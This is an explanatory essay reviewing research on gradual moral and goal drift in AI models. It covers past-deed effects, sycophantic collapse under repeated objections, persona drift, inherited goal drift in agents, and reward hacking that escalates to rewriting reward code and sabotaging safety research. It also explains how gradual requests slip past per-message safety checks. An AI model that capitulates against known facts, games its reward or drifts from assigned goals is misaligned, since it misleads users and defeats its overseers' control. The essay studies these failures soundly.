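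*TPvG* (2026) reports a related comparison in which eleven models decided how much money to keep in a moral choice, either in one reply or through a sequence of decisions. On average, they kept £6.03 more in the sequential versions, and people showed the same broad pattern. Because the study varied the response format, the format could explain the difference as easily as the earlier decisions could.

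### What an earlier good or bad deed does

When a model plays a character, the character's past actions can influence the model's choice even when they are irrelevant to the decision. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, told models to play a character such as Alex, described one thing Alex did last week, and then presented a choice. In one case, a utility company has mistakenly credited Alex with €30, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. The options were the same whether the earlier event was good, bad or neutral, such as "having an opinion" in the sample prompt.

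To remove the randomness of single replies, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of counting its answers. They averaged over different orders of the options so that a preference for the letter A would not affect the result. They tested eight small models with public weights from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen and Ministral families.

Their main measure is the log-odds of the most moral option:

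log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the model returns all the money, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose p is 60% after a neutral event and 70% after a good one. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and their logarithms are 0.41 and 0.85, so the good event adds 0.44. Changes that look small in percentages can be large in log-odds. A rise from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7, as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

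The table shows the results in percentage points, compared with a neutral event. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | After a good deed | After a bad deed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7* | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1* | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3* | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2* | −2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8* | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 |
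| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

A good deed made the moral choice more likely in every model, though the change was sometimes tiny. Bad deeds had smaller and less certain effects. Measured in log-odds, only Llama 3.2 3B became clearly less moral after a bad deed. La Cava and Tagarelli describe Ministral as compensating for bad deeds, as a guilty person might, but the interval for that change includes zero.

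People in similar experiments show two opposite tendencies, consistency with their past behavior and moral licensing, but these models showed only consistency. This may be weak evidence of how the models treat their own conduct, because they had to play Alex, and someone who helped a neighbor last week is more likely than average to return the €30. A model that has learned from stories how characters behave could be making a reasonable guess about what Alex would do, with no change in what it counts as right.

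Two further checks suggest the effect depends only partly on Alex's morals. In three models, good news with no moral content also made the moral choice clearly more likely, and only two models responded clearly more to good deeds than to such news. When a different person did the deed, its effect shrank in four models but remained in three. Some of the shift may come from pleasant text earlier in the prompt.

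La Cava and Tagarelli also gave models up to three past deeds at once. Each additional good deed raised the log-odds of the moral choice in five of the eight models. Bad deeds mostly had effects close to zero. Each additional bad deed lowered the log-odds only in Llama 3.2 3B, while several bad deeds made the moral choice more likely in Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral. This is the study's closest test of a slippery slope, and it offers little support for one. But the deeds were independent and did not grow worse, so the study did not test a series in which each act made the next look minor.

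The study also compared each model's internal activity after good and neutral deeds, which bears on whether an observer fails to notice something or notices it and lets it pass. The researchers took the average difference in activity as a direction. In OLMo 2 7B, activity along this direction was higher for the good deed than for its neutral counterpart in 75% of new pairs, so the model held information about the deed even though the deed had barely changed its choices.

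Adding the same direction to a model's activity after a neutral deed made the moral choice more likely, by as much as 17.1 points in Gemma 2 2B, and subtracting it made that choice less likely, by as much as 16.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. Researchers could use this method on a gradual series of acts to check whether a model's internal activity reflects that the acts are getting worse even while its verdicts stay the same, which they have no comparable way to check in an auditor.

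### Cynical stories and repeated pressure

Reading many accounts of other people's wrongdoing can also affect a model's moral judgments. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, had models read long negative stories and then answer standard moral questions with agreed answers. After 100 violent first-person stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B's from 53% to 39%. Llama-3.3-Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, hardly changed. Everyday stories about deception, privacy violations and mistreatment also lowered accuracy in several models.

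A model's moral judgments can become less accurate because it grows too lenient or too strict. According to Yu and colleagues, the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongs, while Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 became too strict and condemned harmless behavior. Only the first group resembles people on a slippery slope. The second looks more like the students in Levari's experiment, who grew stricter about ambiguous proposals. However, the students grew stricter as clear wrongs became rarer, whereas the models did so after reading about many of them.

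The study compared long stories with no stories, so part of the loss could come from the length of the text. An equally long set of cheerful or neutral stories would have tested this. Length can't explain everything, because first-person stories did more damage than third-person versions with the same content. Stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people also did the most damage to answers on questions about vulnerable people. The results mention two Qwen models, but the list of ten tested models contains none.

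Yu and colleagues also looked at advice. Before the stories, a model told a bullied student to talk to someone they trusted. After stories about bullying that nobody stopped, it told the student not to expect understanding from teachers or classmates. The researchers give similar examples for several kinds of advice but do not count how often such changes occurred, so these may be the most striking cases.

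All the measurements were taken before or after the stories, so they can't show whether judgment declined gradually. One remedy the researchers suggest is to clear the earlier text from time to time, which would be like consulting someone who hadn't seen it, but they did not report testing this.

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, measured models repeatedly while a conversation put them under growing pressure, for example from urgency or conflicts of interest. They found that DeepSeek-v3 drifted most and Llama 3 8B least, with GPT-4o in between. Automatic detectors scored the replies for toxic language, risky advice and refusals, so the study did not test whether the models came to judge an act differently.

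The evidence for drift is weak even on those terms. The formula for accumulated drift adds up the size of every change between consecutive rounds, so the total can never go down. A model whose score alternated between 0.2 and 0.3 for ten rounds would accumulate a drift of 0.9, although it never moved more than 0.1 from where it started. The tables meant to give each model's average drift contain algebraic symbols instead of numbers, so readers can't judge how large the differences were.

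*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested how models that handle both images and text respond when a user directly contradicts their moral verdicts. Every model became less accurate afterwards on one set of questions, but accuracy often rose on another.

Giving way to the user could produce both results. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and changes 30% of its answers when the user objects, regardless of whether those answers were right. A model that starts at 70% correct would fall to 58%, because it would abandon more right answers than wrong ones, while one that starts at 40% would rise to 46%. Accuracy on the second set was mostly below 50%, which fits this explanation. There were only two turns, and the user's message challenged the first verdict instead of building on it, so the test measured the effect of pressure to agree rather than escalation by small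 steps.

### Whether newer models drift

Most of the models in these studies are old for this field. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for verdicts from models available by the spring of 2025, and La Cava and Tagarelli used small models that can run on a single computer. The most capable models of 2026 may behave better or worse.

Researchers have tested newer models on related questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks the replies of 26 models for undesirable conduct, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. It mostly scores the first reply in a conversation. A smaller part uses 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first problem appears after the opening turn, but it measures how models treat users, not how they judge other people's acts. *History Anchors* (2026), which includes Claude Opus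 4.7, found that a record of earlier unsafe conduct strongly shifted a model's next choice when the instructions also asked it to stay consistent with that record.

The missing test would need only 6,000 conversations per model, most of them a few turns long, if it used 100 final acts, three conditions and 20 repeats of each combination. By comparison, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected more than 129,000 verdicts on their rewritten posts alone.

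## Step-by-step pressure on AI systems in long conversations and tasks

The experiments on moral judgment mostly asked models about other people's acts. But models also act themselves when they advise users, write code and carry out tasks that can last for hours. A long run of earlier steps might change what they do.

Small steps could lead a model into unethical behavior even though it has no client to lose and no guilt that wears off. Its earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so after it has agreed to four requests in a row, the most likely continuation is often to agree to a fifth. This resembles the induction mechanism, except that the model's input contains the precedent word for word.

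Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes research that traced sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth, partly to biases in these ratings. So a user who objects for the tenth time is pushing the model toward agreement, which its training already favors.

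Many safety checks judge each message or action separately against a fixed standard. These checks don't become more lenient as a conversation goes on, but they can't detect a purpose that only becomes clear over several messages. The model receives the whole conversation, but may become more permissive as it continues. As a result, a series of gradual requests can sometimes obtain what a model would refuse if asked directly.

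### Users who keep disagreeing

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who was sure of something false. Each conversation opened with a question that took a false claim or a stereotype for granted, such as the idea that stoplights detect cars by their weight. After each reply from the model being tested, the simulated user objected with a new one-sentence argument, for up to 25 turns. Another model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position. The conversation ended if the tested model stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice, which Tang and colleagues call collapse.

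They used 100 questions of each kind. The table shows how often four commercial models had collapsed by the 5th and 25th turns.

| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

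These are high rates for models released in 2026, and a test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of the failures. But they don't show that the models became more likely to fail on each turn as the conversation went on. The rates are cumulative, so they can't fall as turns are added. Similarly, someone who rolls a die 25 times is more likely to get a six than someone who rolls it five times, even though the chance on each roll stays the same.

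A better measure is how often a model that has held out so far collapses in the next five turns. Based on the published totals, Claude Sonnet 5's rate on false facts was 42% in turns 1 to 5, then 34%, 21%, 7% and 7% in the following five-turn blocks. The other three models also had lower rates in the last five turns than in the first five. If each objection weakened the model a little, the rate should rise. The rate probably falls partly because the models give up their least secure facts early, which could hide some gradual weakening. GPT-5.6 Terra's results on stereotypes fit that pattern better, since the model never collapsed in the first five turns but did so on ten questions in the next five.

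Tang and colleagues also found that a drop in a model's firmness score was a poor predictor of later collapse, and that models sometimes recovered after partly giving way. The simulated user kept pressing the same claim and never asked for anything worse, so the study had an equivalent of the constant group in Welsh's cheating experiment but not of the gradual group.

Other comparisons of short and long exchanges have produced conflicting results. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that models had shown they could answer. In all three models tested, several rounds of a wrong opinion changed more answers than one round did. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the reasoning of models that handle images. Several turns of pressure raised it on a set of questions about medical images but lowered it on the other sets.

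Results also depend on how a study defines giving way to pressure. According to *FIGS* (2026), the studies that first defined sycophancy did not distinguish acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. *SPINE*'s strict definition avoids that problem but misses other failures. For example, a reply that advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them did not count as collapse because it never stated the stereotype outright.

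Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, which offers a rough way to check whether they "noticed". DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, held the correct position on stoplights until turn 12. In its reasoning, it then called agreeing with the user a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. The correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check, depending on the model and the kind of question.

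This looks more like an accountant signing accounts they know are wrong than one who hasn't noticed the errors. Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the model chooses to please the user goes further than the evidence, because a model can write down a fact that has little influence on its reply.

Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44% of the time, compared with 20% for appeals to logic and 22% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's replies were already weakening.

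### Drift from the default character

Developers train chat models to behave as helpful assistants, but a model can move away from that character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) calls this persona drift and cites a 2024 study that found it within eight rounds when a Llama model talked to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three models with public weights while the models played 275 roles, such as a ghost or a reviewer, and while they answered as themselves. They subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the "assistant axis". A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

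Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

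The drift may not have built on itself, though. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, these models drift because the user's messages change, whereas in the moving-reference model the standard shifts. These explanations are hard to separate because what users write also depends on the conversation so far. Sending the last message alone in a new conversation would help show how much the history matters.

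Models could also drift back. In one conversation, a model that started out playing an unethical character returned to its normal range after the user asked a series of ordinary explanatory questions.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to stop the drift, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position falls to 3, the formula adds 2 to bring it back to 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. τ stays the same however long the conversation lasts.

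Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that push a model into a harmful role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But Lu and colleagues used simulated users, and none of their models was among the most capable available. Capping also doesn't help if the model's usual character is itself willing to do something wrong.

### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then came under pressure to pursue the other goal, through news articles and emails from staff and investors, but no one ordered them to switch.

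The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests according to its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. All four models drifted, and their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated a goal of maximizing profits. A stronger instruction to follow only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every model. With extra software support, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), even in the hardest setting.

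In another version, agents pursued a temporary goal before returning to their main one. The longer they had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted afterwards. The temporary phase did not escalate, so this is closer to routinization than to a slippery slope. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents repeat earlier patterns more as their history grows.

Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the full history of GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and had it take over the task. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh, but now mostly continued the older model's drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently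 across the different settings.

Models that inherit a record of drift from the original goal don't always adopt the wrong goal themselves. In one test, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones their predecessor had bought.

Menon and colleagues also let models work toward profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the original instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, whereas the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering did much better. The models that failed were apparently influenced more by their earlier actions than by the new instructions.

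### What developers report

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges than in short ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

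OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If that figure counts conversations, a 95% rate means one in 20 goes wrong. If it counts replies, and failures are independent, the same rate means only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would be free of failures.

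OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after training, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

Developers' 2026 safety reports mostly describe steady or better behavior in conversations of several turns. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in these conversations, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when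 risk emerges from the broader context instead of an explicit request.

The Sonnet 5 and Astra claims concern the right ability, because a model that recognizes early where a series of requests is heading can respond before the worst one. But the companies ran these tests themselves, and none of these summaries compares how a model responds to the same final request when it follows gradual escalation and when it is made at the start.

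### Small cheats in training

Drift within a conversation does not change the model itself, so the next user starts with the same model. Training changes the model for everyone, and if it rewards a minor cheat, the model might learn something more general than that cheat.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehavior, from political flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, which the models had never been trained to do. The models did so in fewer than 1% of attempts. Training on more of the earlier stages generally led to more cheating in the later ones. Retraining the models not to cheat in the early stages reduced how often they rewrote their reward code but did not eliminate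 the behavior.

Of these experiments, this one most resembles a slippery slope, since a model that had learned milder cheats sometimes went on to a worse one. But the models were from 2024, and the worst behavior was rare. The experiment also doesn't show that the order of the steps mattered, because the models that went through more stages also got more practice at cheating.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a later Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. At about the time the model learned to earn the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking, measures of much worse conduct rose sharply, including sabotage of code for safety research. The researchers had not trained the model to do any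 of those things.

A small wrong led to larger ones without intermediate steps. The model seems to have learned something broad from cheating, perhaps that it was the kind of system that cheats.

One of the remedies supports that reading. When the researchers told the model during training that taking the shortcut was acceptable, it still learned to take the shortcut, but the worse conduct mostly did not appear. Theories of human slippery slopes would suggest the opposite, since they hold that calling a wrong acceptable helps people go further. The difference may be that the researchers really did permit the shortcut, whereas investors have not permitted the fraud that an accountant calls "aggressive" accounting. A model with permission to take a shortcut is not breaking a rule, so it has less reason to generalize to breaking others.

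### Clean contexts and separate reviewers

The simplest way to get a model to judge a question without the influence of earlier turns is to start a new conversation. In *SPINE*, the four commercial models gave the correct fact on 92 to 98 of the 100 questions on the first turn, but after 25 turns they still held it on only 3 to 35. Asking the original question again in a new conversation should therefore recover most of the lost answers.

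But the history that can pull a model off course may also be the only evidence that something is wrong, and a new conversation loses it. A question that looks ordinary alone can mean something different from a user who described harmful plans an hour earlier. For this reason, OpenAI carries short notes about earlier safety concerns into later conversations in rare, high-risk cases.

Giving a new model the full history doesn't necessarily solve this, as the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini showed. But those models had to continue the work, and a reviewer that only has to judge it might treat the history as a record of someone else's actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. It found that models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it than when they judge the same action in a new conversation.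 The study did not test long tasks, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

Checking only the latest step can also miss a problem with the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases during limited internal use of a long-running model in which each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole run of actions and can stop the session. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember better helped them stay within bounds for longer.

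OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the actions they missed to be minor. It did not publish the rates, and it introduced the monitor alongside other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

The monitor has a weakness also found in auditing. When it stops a session, it alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let the model continue. The user usually wants the task finished, and so has an interest in deciding that the alarm was false. If many alarms are false, the user may also get used to dismissing them. Sending serious alarms to someone with no stake in the task would be closer to the auditing arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

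The test suggested earlier for audit partners would also work for an agent whose conduct gradually worsens. Researchers could compare how the final act is judged by the agent itself, by a new model that sees only that act, and by one that reviews the whole history. They could also add a model that has taken over the agent's work. No published study appears to have compared all four.

### How far the comparison with people goes

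The closest parallel is the inherited audit file, because auditors and models can both continue a predecessor's mistakes. The explanations based on emotion and self-interest transfer less well. A model has no partnership to protect and no past signature to defend to a regulator. Training a model to please users can produce something that looks like self-interest, but removing the resulting habit of agreeing may require retraining, whereas changing an auditor's pay can be quick.

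Memory also works differently in AI models than in people. A model's instructions stay in its input until the conversation becomes too long and the software shortens it. If the model loses track of them before then, it is often because later text has outweighed them. Repeating the instructions could help, whereas repeating a moral reminder did little for people who already knew that they were cheating.

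It is easier to bring in a new copy of a model than a new auditor, but the copy is less independent than a second person would be. If a model misses 10% of problems because of how its developers trained it, a new copy may miss the same 10%, so two checks would catch no more than one. Starting with a clean context removes the influence of the conversation, but only a person or a differently trained model can catch the mistakes that the copies share.
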